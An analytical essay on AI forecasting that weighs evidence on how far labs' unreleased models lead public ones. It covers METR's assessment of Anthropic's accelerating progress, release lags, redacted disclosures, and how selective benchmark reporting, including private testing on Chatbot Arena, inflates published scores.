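METR's timing method explains part of that gap. It timed its benchmark tasks with generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the code may work up to ten times faster. Even with a full tenfold adjustment, a gap of three to four times would remain. Naam accepts that the benchmark and OpenAI's tasks aren't alike, but he says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

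How fast real-world ability is growing depends heavily on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives unaided success rates for two ranges of task length. Fitting METR's curve through them, with each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives rough horizons for both months:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
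| Success on 2–4 hour tasks (OpenAI) | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks (OpenAI) | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon (fitted) | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| 80% horizon (fitted) | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, faster than the seven-month doubling in METR's 2025 paper, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Two points are weak support for a curve, especially for the 80% figures, which lie far below both ranges. Still, the fit suggests that Naam is right about slow growth in reliable work, and that a forecaster who cares about 50% success could see rapid progress in the same records.

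Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, thinks the higher success rate is the one that matters. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) he calls 50% a low bar, since he considers unreliability the main weakness of generative AI.

OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If researchers now delegate harder work, OpenAI's success rates understate how much the agents have improved, but if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit agents, the rates overstate it. The mix of tasks affects the overall rate because success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

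Naam's best evidence is OpenAI's private data, from tasks that nobody outside the company can rerun. In practice he asks for enough published detail that outsiders can do their own calculations, which is a looser standard than independent testing. OpenAI's records meet that standard better than a single index score does, and they include results that a company trying only to impress would have left out. By the same standard, Naam faults Anthropic for its redactions, which he calls irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace soon.

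Sceptics also point to motive. The day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Marcus complained in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* (2026) that Anthropic had switched off a protective barrier in the cybersecurity test, and that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work. He wrote, "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played". By November, Anthropic was preparing a share sale that could be the largest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), and a company about to sell shares gains from looking far ahead of its rivals.

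### The dispute over Mythos Preview's jump

The two sides disagreed most directly over Anthropic's AECI, on which Mythos Preview rose well above the company's earlier trend. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare the model with OpenAI's. On his chart, earlier Claude models had consistently trailed OpenAI's by a wide margin, and Mythos Preview was narrowly ahead. He concluded that Anthropic had caught up and that the frontier as a whole had not accelerated. In November he still attributed much of the company's acceleration to catching up.

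Two features of Anthropic's index could make the jump look bigger than it was. Todd's best guess is that the AECI has more coding and agentic tests than Epoch AI's index, which depends more on mathematics at the top end, so a model that improved most at coding would gain more on the AECI. Todd also heard that Anthropic's scores were too high because it had assigned the value of 130 to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. That would make Mythos Preview look better against rivals' models, but it couldn't have created the break in Anthropic's own trend, because a misplaced anchor only shifts or stretches the whole scale, and a straight trend would stay straight.

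In *Claude Mythos #3* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted that the conversion was probably meaningful but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that Claude models had always done worse on the ECI than their general ability suggested, and that Mythos Preview should have had the same weaknesses. If it stopped underperforming, something had changed, so he thought it should be compared with earlier Claude models. Greenblatt doubted that Naam's analysis was meaningful at all.

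Naam and Mowshowitz can both be right, because they address different questions. A forecaster who wants to know when any AI will reach a given score needs the frontier across all labs, which Mythos Preview hardly changed on Naam's conversion. Anthropic's own trend is the one to use for judging whether Anthropic is speeding up. The two charts don't confirm each other because, as a reader pointed out under Todd's post, Naam's chart converts Anthropic's scores, so an error in them would affect both.

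### How much insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, questions how much there is to find out inside a lab. He compared a job at a frontier lab with a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know some months from now. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful if the ball saw 2.5 months ahead, and lab staff he asked gave similar answers. The public ECI rises about 14 points a year, so 2.5 months of progress is about three points.

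Even that overstates what insiders know about capabilities, because the estimate covers everything useful for making AI go well. Shlegeris thinks the most valuable private knowledge is about how labs train models to behave safely, followed by early knowledge of a model's abilities and, last, technical secrets about its design.

He grants that labs used to keep important models hidden for a long time. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months, counting from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name Q*. Competition has since pushed labs to release models sooner after testing. He notes that even when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it published the test results about a month after staff began using the model. By the dates on the system card, the wait was 42 days,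 which is still short.

Insiders also get things wrong. The reaction to ChatGPT surprised even people who had worked on it. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most staff at American labs seem to have expected. Employees see their own company's models but, apart from rumours, learn about competitors' models only when the public does. Labs also restrict information internally. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is somewhat more than halfway from an outside researcher's to the chief executive's.

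ChatGPT's makers misjudged how people would react to abilities the makers already knew about, and staff at American labs had no inside information about DeepSeek. Neither surprise suggests that employees misjudge how their own unreleased model performs on a test, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know.

Some of his concessions matter more for long-range forecasts than any single benchmark score. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, rules for dividing computing power between a model's size and its training data, before Google DeepMind published them. He thinks OpenAI's staff also learned well before others that scaling up reinforcement learning on long tasks would not be enough for massive gains. Knowledge like that changes how fast forecasters should expect progress to be, and outsiders can't get it by waiting for the next benchmark result.

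The 2.5-month figure is also specific to Shlegeris, who talks to lab staff constantly and hears the rumours. Someone who reads only published documents would presumably learn more from a job inside a lab. Writing in May 2026, Shlegeris expected the figure to change. He expected competition to shrink the insiders' advantage for a while, but a lab that pulled ahead by using its own AI for research would be under less pressure to release models, and the advantage could then become much larger. By early November, Anthropic had finished three models it had not released, according to The Indian Express, so the change he described may have begun.

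OpenAI's internal index offers some support for relying on public trends. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the public trend is 14 points a year since late 2024. Extending the public trend would have come close to the internal figure, although the two cover different periods.

### Common ground

Nobody in this debate denies that labs have better models than the ones available to the public. Naam objects to what people infer from the scores. He too expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

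It is also widely accepted that the indices capture tidy tasks better than messy ones. According to Infobae, METR warned that Anthropic's index measures work that is easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement, but added that more automation of research could have the opposite effect. OpenAI likewise cautioned in its September report that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its figures on agent use.

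All of them want labs to publish more. Naam wants labs to compete on transparency. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should read METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require more disclosure about the most capable internal systems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for releasing almost nothing about how it ran the survey behind the 4x claim, even though that claim was nearly the only direct public evidence of acceleration. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish conceded, in the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, that outsiders struggle to judge how fast research inside the labs is moving.

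Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Wildeford and Mowshowitz care most about when labs will automate their own research, which will happen on internal models regardless of which models the public can use. Naam wants to know when AI will do long, messy jobs reliably, and Shlegeris wants to know what a safety researcher misses by working outside a lab. A forecaster predicting the top score on a public leaderboard can give unreleased models less weight than one predicting when Anthropic will automate its research.

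### Four questions that divide them

When they are forecasting the same thing, the remaining disagreement comes down to four questions about evidence.

1. How large is the internal lead, and how stable is it? If labs stay a steady two or three months ahead, a forecaster can shift the public trend forward and otherwise rely on it, much as Shlegeris's estimate implies. If the lead is growing, as Delaney and Acharya expected, public models will understate both the level and the speed of progress.

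2. How biased are the results that labs publish? Marcus thinks that easy test conditions flattered Mythos Preview, and Naam thinks that benchmarks in general favour tasks a computer can mark. But a lab can also have reasons to play its progress down, such as avoiding alarm or keeping its methods from competitors. KSL reports that METR compared Anthropic's public Risk Report of August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. A forecaster therefore needs to know the direction of the bias as well as its size, and both may differ from one disclosure to the next.

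3. Do scores remain comparable across labs, versions of a test and periods? Naam's case against the Mythos jump relies on converting one index into another. His case about real work relies on OpenAI's staff delegating a similar mix of tasks each month. The argument for starting from internal models relies on comparability too, since Anthropic's trend is informative only if a point on the AECI means much the same for Model 4 as it did for older Claude models. If that fails, a line drawn through many accurate scores can still have the wrong slope.

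4. Can third parties supply the missing check? METR saw much of the data that Naam wants published, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most useful. Reviewers can reach critical conclusions, as METR did about the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report. They may also soon see more, since OpenAI has agreed to let some evaluators work inside the company, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026). If reviewers can examine unreleased models and publish enough for others to follow their reasoning, Naam would have much less cause to discount internal results. If they can't, forecasters must decide how far to trust a reviewer whose evidence they haven't seen.

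## How far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

The first of those questions is how big the labs' internal lead is and whether it is growing. The lead can be measured in points, as the gap between the best internal model and the best public one on an index such as the ECI on a given date. It can also be measured in time, as release lag or catch-up time. Release lag is how many months customers wait for a model to be released, but some models never are. Catch-up time is how long it takes for any public model, from any company, to do as well as the unreleased one. It matters more for most forecast questions, because they are about when a score will appear and rarely about which model gets it.

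### Dated cases

OpenAI's mathematics model of July 2025, which Delaney and Acharya expected to stay in-house for months, shows how the two clocks can differ. OpenAI announced that the model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI, rather than the competition's coordinators, and OpenAI accepted a score only when all three agreed. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini, whose proofs the coordinators did mark. The second result makes the first easier to believe, though it isn't direct evidence that OpenAI's proofs were correct.

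Public models were far behind. When the independent site MathArena tested the best of them on the same six problems, none scored high enough for a bronze medal.

Public models took somewhere between four and nine months to catch up. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which anyone can download, and claimed a gold-level score on the 2025 problems. Four months is a low estimate because the score was DeepSeek's own claim and the problems and their solutions had been online since the summer. The nine-month estimate comes from a test on new problems. By April 2026 Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview listed a public model, GPT-5.4, at 95.2% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a similar but separate competition.

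A lead of a few months can produce a large score gap on a single hard benchmark. Under the ECI formula, a model that leads another by five ECI points should score between 60% and 74% on a benchmark where the weaker model scores 50%, depending on the benchmark's slope. Where the weaker model already scores 95%, the same lead adds only two or three percentage points. Forecasters therefore can't convert a large gap on one benchmark into months without knowing how hard that benchmark is for both models.

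The table lists the Olympiad model with the other cases that have usable dates. The training dates for Models 2, 3 and 4 come from METR, as reported by The Indian Express.

| Model | Counting from | Counting to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | end of main training | release, March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023, when the project already existed | public announcement, 2024 | about 10 months |
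| o3 | announcement, 20 December 2024 | release, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | announcement, July 2025 | public models catch up | 4 to 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | first internal use, 24 February 2026 | limited release, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | end of training, July 2026 | unreleased on 5 November | over 3 months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | end of training, August or September 2026 | unreleased on 5 November | over 5 weeks |
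| Anthropic's Model 4 | end of training, September or October 2026 | unreleased on 5 November | at least a week |

The rows use different starting points, so their average would be meaningless, and there are too few to show whether lags are growing. They do contradict the simplest version of the claim that labs are hiding their models for longer and longer, since GPT-4 and o1 stayed hidden longer than Mythos Preview did. But Mythos Preview's 42 days end at a limited release, and most customers waited longer for anything as good. Anthropic judged that even Claude Opus 4.8, a later model on general sale, did not advance beyond Mythos Preview.

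Model 2's lead is harder to judge, because Anthropic had no plans to release it. METR's data also include a 2022 model codenamed "Unreleased 2022", so keeping a model in-house isn't new for the company. Model 2's release lag may never end, but its catch-up time could be short. In August it led Mythos 5 by 1.5 points on the AECI, and at Anthropic's recent pace the company's best models gain that much in about three weeks.

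Model 4 may already be public. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses from the model's timing and high score that it belongs to the Mythos family. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's report. If Model 4 became those products, it was released between eleven days and ten weeks after its training ended.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

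The most detailed evidence about any lab's internal models is the assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

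Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data it received. Anthropic provided scores for internal models on its benchmarks and on the AECI, along with sample tasks. It also provided historical figures on training compute and on how efficiently it turns compute into ability, which can improve through better algorithms, better data or better use of chips. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own, and it held about 15 interviews.

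METR's access had limits. Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR depended heavily on two Anthropic researchers who collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback. It considered them the best-informed people at the company on this question, but called its information pipeline relatively narrow. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

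METR got its ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) by comparing how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models grew before and after October 2025. Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a passage of METR's report in the Associated Press's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026).

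METR's overall judgment differs slightly from that measurement and is less precise. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the team still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence. They had started out expecting no large acceleration, because each further advance in AI tends to take more resources than the last and progress depends on growing computing power. To overcome both, a lab would need some other input to grow remarkably fast, according to the German reprint of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

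### What the estimates mean in months

METR's ratio matters for the size of the internal lead because it sets the exchange rate between points and time. The calculation is:

months of lead = 12 × (lead in points) / (points gained per year)

A five-point lead on the AECI equals four months of progress at 15 points a year, which was roughly Anthropic's earlier pace, and about two months at 1.9 times that pace. The next table applies the 15-point pace to each published estimate.

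| Estimate | Ratio to earlier pace | Points a year | Value of a 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1.0 | 15 | 4.0 months |
| METR, lowest result across analysis choices | 1.1 | 16.5 | 3.6 months |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 | 21 | 2.9 months |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 25.5 | 2.4 months |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 | 28.5 | 2.1 months |
| METR, highest result across analysis choices | 2.9 | 43.5 | 1.4 months |

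Bot Mutiny reports the range from 1.1 to 2.9, which METR got by varying its analysis. The lower end is well below that of the confidence interval, which is 1.5. The interval allows for noise in the scores if METR's main method is right, whereas the range allows for the method being wrong. A reader who has no view on which method is best should use the range, which is wider and includes the possibility of hardly any acceleration.

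The all-developer figure of 1.4 is the most relevant for forecasting when any AI will reach a given score. METR offered two explanations for why it is lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its later growth was a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores overstate their abilities and 1.4 understates how fast the frontier is moving. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, close to the old pace, which fits the idea that the acceleration is mostly Anthropic's. But METR had internal data only from Anthropic, so the all-developer figure presumably combines Anthropic's unreleased models with other developers' public ones and could miss an acceleration inside another lab.

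Including the newest unreleased models raised METR's estimate above the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card, as Infobae explains, but the rise was modest and amounts to about three points a year. The Haiku card had already disclosed more than three-quarters of the speed-up that METR measured.

The ratio depends equally on the earlier pace, which is also uncertain. METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a fair baseline were 18 points a year instead of 15, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. Other uncertainties could raise the estimate. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it noted that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google suggest the opposite for those companies, so the AECI's relation to real work may differ between labs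 or kinds of work.

### Jump or acceleration

Anthropic's trend could have steepened because progress sped up or because Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. A jump from a single change, such as a much larger model, would widen the internal lead until customers got a comparable model, and the lead would then return to its old size. A steady acceleration would keep the lead in points wide for as long as it lasted.

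Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, written after the Mythos Preview announcement, took seriously the possibility that the jump in progress was a one-off. It cited leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus line. If Anthropic had used more computing power than its trend implied, later models might fall back to a slower pace, although perhaps still faster than before. The piece could not test this idea because it found no reliable figures for the computing power behind recent models.

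METR saw Anthropic's training figures and said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The later models also continued the upward trend. Both are good reasons to doubt that the jump was temporary, but the first relies on data that Anthropic has not published.

A mixture of the two also fits. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways, with help from Claude, and found that a substantial jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace matches the data quite well. If the earlier pace was 15 points a year, the new pace is about 24.5 points a year, four fewer than METR's estimate. The two projections differ by less than two months of progress at METR's pace after one year, but by 12 points after three years, enough to change the answer to most forecast questions.

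dprkay also read a direct measure of the gap off the chart. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each share a date with a public model, and they score 1.6 or 1.7 points higher. dprkay takes the matching dates to mean that the internal and public models in each pair are different checkpoints of the same underlying model. At 29 points a year, the gap is worth about three weeks of progress, and at the older pace nearly six. This is one person's reading of a chart, and it leaves out Model 4, which had no public counterpart on it. Still, it agrees with the 1.5-point lead that Anthropic gave for Model 2 in August. On the index, then, Anthropic's customers seem to have been weeks behind its staff for much of the summer.

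The index may understate the difference for research, the use that matters most for forecasting automated AI development. Model 2's lead was much larger on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, though that test has its own problems.

### Whether AI will widen the lead

Labs have the most reason to hold back a model when it speeds up their own research, so the future size of the lead depends partly on how much of the acceleration in AI progress AI is causing. METR guesses that AI is causing most of it, perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

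Infobae reports that METR treated the staff's own estimates of a twelvefold productivity gain as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although they described "signs of life".

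If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the increase implies that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. That is just short of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is a doubling from AI alone. To meet it, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one, which is within the range METR wouldn't find surprising.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of that possibility 113 days after 15 July. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models, Model 3 and Model 4.

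METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and that its understanding of those limits had changed several times as more information came in.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists evidence that METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers get only a summary of what METR saw, not the full description.

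The public version therefore contains the AECI trend but little of the evidence about what caused it. Mowshowitz assumes that the redacted evidence strengthens the case, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it into one picture. Readers can infer that the redacted evidence didn't overturn METR's conclusion of a doubling, but not that it would persuade a sceptic.

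Anthropic's August Risk Report was vaguer about how much AI speeds up research in its public version than in its private one, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a second-hand account by a consultant. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa writes, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator. If Brinsa is right, the public statement was literally accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR's complaint that the public report understated the acceleration seems to be about this kind of vagueness.

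Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who replied to METR, wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, he defended the redactions, saying that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive. He argued that publishing them would also help other developers go faster and so worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off that the company was still weighing.

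The argument is reasonable for training methods, because a competitor could copy those, but it is much weaker for scores. A competitor couldn't learn how to build an unnamed model from an entry showing its AECI score on a certain date, and Anthropic let METR publish a chart with several such entries.

### How a changing lag distorts the public trend

Forecasters who can see only public models can estimate the pace of internal progress if they know how the release lag is changing. A constant lag delays the public trend without changing its slope, and a growing lag makes the slope shallower.

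Suppose internal models improve by 15 points a year and the lag grows from two months to five within that year. The public frontier then gains 9/12 of 15 points, or 11.25. In general:

public pace = internal pace × (1 − months of lag added per month)

| Lag at start of year | Lag at end | Internal gain | Public gain | Lead at start | Lead at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 15 | 15 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
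| 2 months | 5 months | 15 | 11.25 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 5 months | 2 months | 15 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 2.5 |

The last row matters because labs may recently have been shortening their lags, which would make the error go the other way. GPT-4 reached the public in March 2023 after about seven months, and Mythos Preview reached its first customers in April 2026 after about six weeks. If those two cases were typical, public models would have covered about 43 months of internal progress in 37 months, and the public trend would have overstated the internal pace by about 15%. Two cases can't establish that this happened, especially since the models come from different companies and their lags are measured between different start and end points. But a forecaster who corrects the public trend upwards for growing secrecy should first check that the lag has grown.

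By the same formula, if Anthropic's internal pace had risen from 15 points a year to 28.5, the lag would have had to grow by nearly six months in one year to hide the acceleration completely and keep the public trend at 15. The dated cases don't suggest growth that large. A lab-wide acceleration of that size should be at least partly visible in public models, and the 1.7 in the Haiku card suggests it was.

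A wider lead in points doesn't always mean a longer lag. With a constant lag of two months, the lead is 2.5 points when models improve by 15 points a year and 4.75 when they improve by 28.5. Staff and reporters who notice that internal models have moved further ahead may be seeing faster progress rather than more secrecy. Leaked descriptions such as "far more capable" fit either explanation.

The measured lead also depends heavily on the date of the comparison. Suppose a lab improves at 28.5 points a year, finishes a better model every three months and releases each one two months later. For two months out of every three, its staff have a model about seven points better than the public's, and for the third month both have the same model. The average lead is 4.75 points, but an outsider who compares the two on a single day will find a lead of either about seven points or zero. METR's report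 appeared four days before Anthropic released two new models, so a comparison made that week may well have measured the lead near its peak.

### Dated scores for every internal model

Labs could settle most of the dispute about the size and growth of the lead by publishing a short list of their large models. For each model, the list would give a codename, the date training finished, the date staff began using it, its score on a fixed index with an error bar, and its release date, or a statement that the lab doesn't plan to release it. Outsiders could then calculate the lag for each model and the lead on any date, and check whether either was growing. The list would have to include models the lab abandoned or considered disappointing, because omitting them could make the lab's internal trend look steeper.

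Anthropic has come closest to publishing a list like this. Training dates for Models 2, 3 and 4 are now public to the nearest month or two, and METR's chart gives scores. Anthropic hasn't published when it first used these three models internally, though it did for Mythos Preview. OpenAI has published a growth rate for its internal version of the ECI. It must have dated scores for the models behind that rate, so it could publish such a list without new tests.

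## How selective reporting distorts the published results

Until labs publish dated scores for every internal model, outsiders see only the results each lab chose to release. Labs distort the record when they choose which results to publish based on the scores. Leaving results out does little harm if a lab always publishes the same ten tests, whatever the scores, because readers still get a fair picture of those ten.

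Selective reporting can push published scores up or down, because a lab gains from high scores when it launches a product and from low scores when it has to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Forecasters therefore need to know a document's purpose before they correct its figures.

### The choices open to a lab

| Choice | What a lab can do | Effect on the published record |
|---|---|---|
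| Benchmark | Publish the tests on which the model gained most | Progress looks broader and faster than it is |
| Checkpoint | Report the highest-scoring saved version, or one that customers never get | Score too high for the released model |
| Run | Report the best of several attempts, or drop bad runs | Score too high |
| Comparison model | Compare with an older model of its own, or run a rival in a weaker harness | Lead too large, though the model's own score may be right |
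| Moment | Announce results long before release, or hold them until release | Ability appears earlier or later in the record |
| Silence | Drop weak results and failed models, or withhold strong results | Trend too steep in one case, frontier too low in the other |

A lab's choice of benchmark or comparison model can change a headline result far more than luck can. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 55 points higher on the Olympiad than Anthropic's previous model and two points higher than OpenAI's model. A lab could report only the 55-point lead without saying anything false.

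The date a forecaster gives an ability depends on which milestone the lab reports, even when the scores stay the same. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February and Anthropic published its scores on 7 April, so a forecaster could date the same ability to February, April or June. General release came 14 to 18 weeks after first use, which is four or five points of progress at 15 AECI points a year. If a forecaster mixes the three kinds of date in one chart, the inconsistent dating will bend the trend.

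### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose a lab has ten checkpoints of equal ability, tests each one once and publishes the highest score. Every score is the true one plus some luck, and the lab has picked the luckiest. On average it will publish:

expected best score = true score + c × SE

SE is the standard error of one score, and c depends on the number of checkpoints. For ten checkpoints, c is 1.54, the average of the largest of ten random draws from a standard bell curve.

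On a test with 43 problems, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 43), or 7.6 points. The best of ten such scores would be about 12 points too high. On a test with 500 problems, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the score of a model that solves 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the best of ten would be about 3 points too high.

| Checkpoints tested | c | Inflation, 43 problems at 50% | Inflation, 500 problems at 80% |
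|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.9 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 15.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 17.1 points | 4.0 points |

Testing more checkpoints helps a lab less and less, but a small test stays risky even if the lab tried only two.

Forecast questions with a fixed threshold are especially vulnerable to selective reporting. On a 100-task benchmark, a model with a true success rate of 76% scores 80% or more about one time in five. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one reaches 80% is about 90%. If the lab publishes its best attempt, a question that resolves on any published score of 80% or more will very probably resolve yes, even though the model's true success rate is only 76%.

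These figures are upper limits for most real cases, because the ten checkpoints take the same test. Part of the luck in a score comes from which problems the test happens to contain. If the problems suit this family of models, all ten checkpoints benefit, and the lab gains nothing on that account by choosing among them. Only the luck that differs between checkpoints inflates the best score. If the scores of any two checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

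expected best score = true score + c × SE × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, the inflation for ten checkpoints falls from 11.7 points to 5.2 on the small test and from 2.8 to 1.2 on the large one.

Suppose every checkpoint always solves 18 of the 43 problems, never solves another 18, and has an even chance on each of the other seven. Each checkpoint would average 50%, but only those seven problems could make scores differ between checkpoints. If the lab reported only the best of ten checkpoints, the score would be about 4.6 points too high on average. If it ran each checkpoint five times and averaged the results, as Anthropic did for most of Mythos Preview's scores, the inflation would drop to about two points.

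Checkpoints also differ in real ability, so the top scorer tends to be better than the average checkpoint. If real ability and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores, about half of the top scorer's lead over the average is real. The other half will tend to disappear in a retest.

Selection among benchmarks works the same way. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival on ten separate tests of 500 problems, with both solving about 80%. The measured gap on each test has a standard error of about 2.5 points if chance affects the two models' scores independently. If the lab announces only its three best results, the new model will appear to lead by an average of 2.7 points across those three tests.

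Selective reporting distorts the slope of a trend less than it distorts a single score. If a lab picks the best of ten checkpoints for every model it releases, all its scores are too high by similar amounts and the slope barely changes. Changing the number of checkpoints tested does distort the slope. A lab that went from testing two checkpoints to testing 27 would add about 1.4 standard errors to its latest score, which is up to 11 points on the 43-problem test and under three on the large one.

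### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of labs choosing among many scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from a record of who beat whom. On the usual scale:

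chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A 100-point lead means that a model wins 64% of its contests, and a 17-point lead means that it wins 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten. Counting a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, Meta had 43. The researchers found no private versions from academic labs. They studied records of about two million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and collected about 5,800 more contests from the site between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models.

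The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained. Many of them work at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, so they instead submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's small models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

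In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators correctly pointed out that the uncertainty ranges of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. The ranges were about 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of roughly 10 or 11 points if they are 95% intervals. With that much noise, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer that picks the highest of several scores tends to pick one inflated by noise. With a standard error of 10.5 points, the best of ten identical models would score about 16 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

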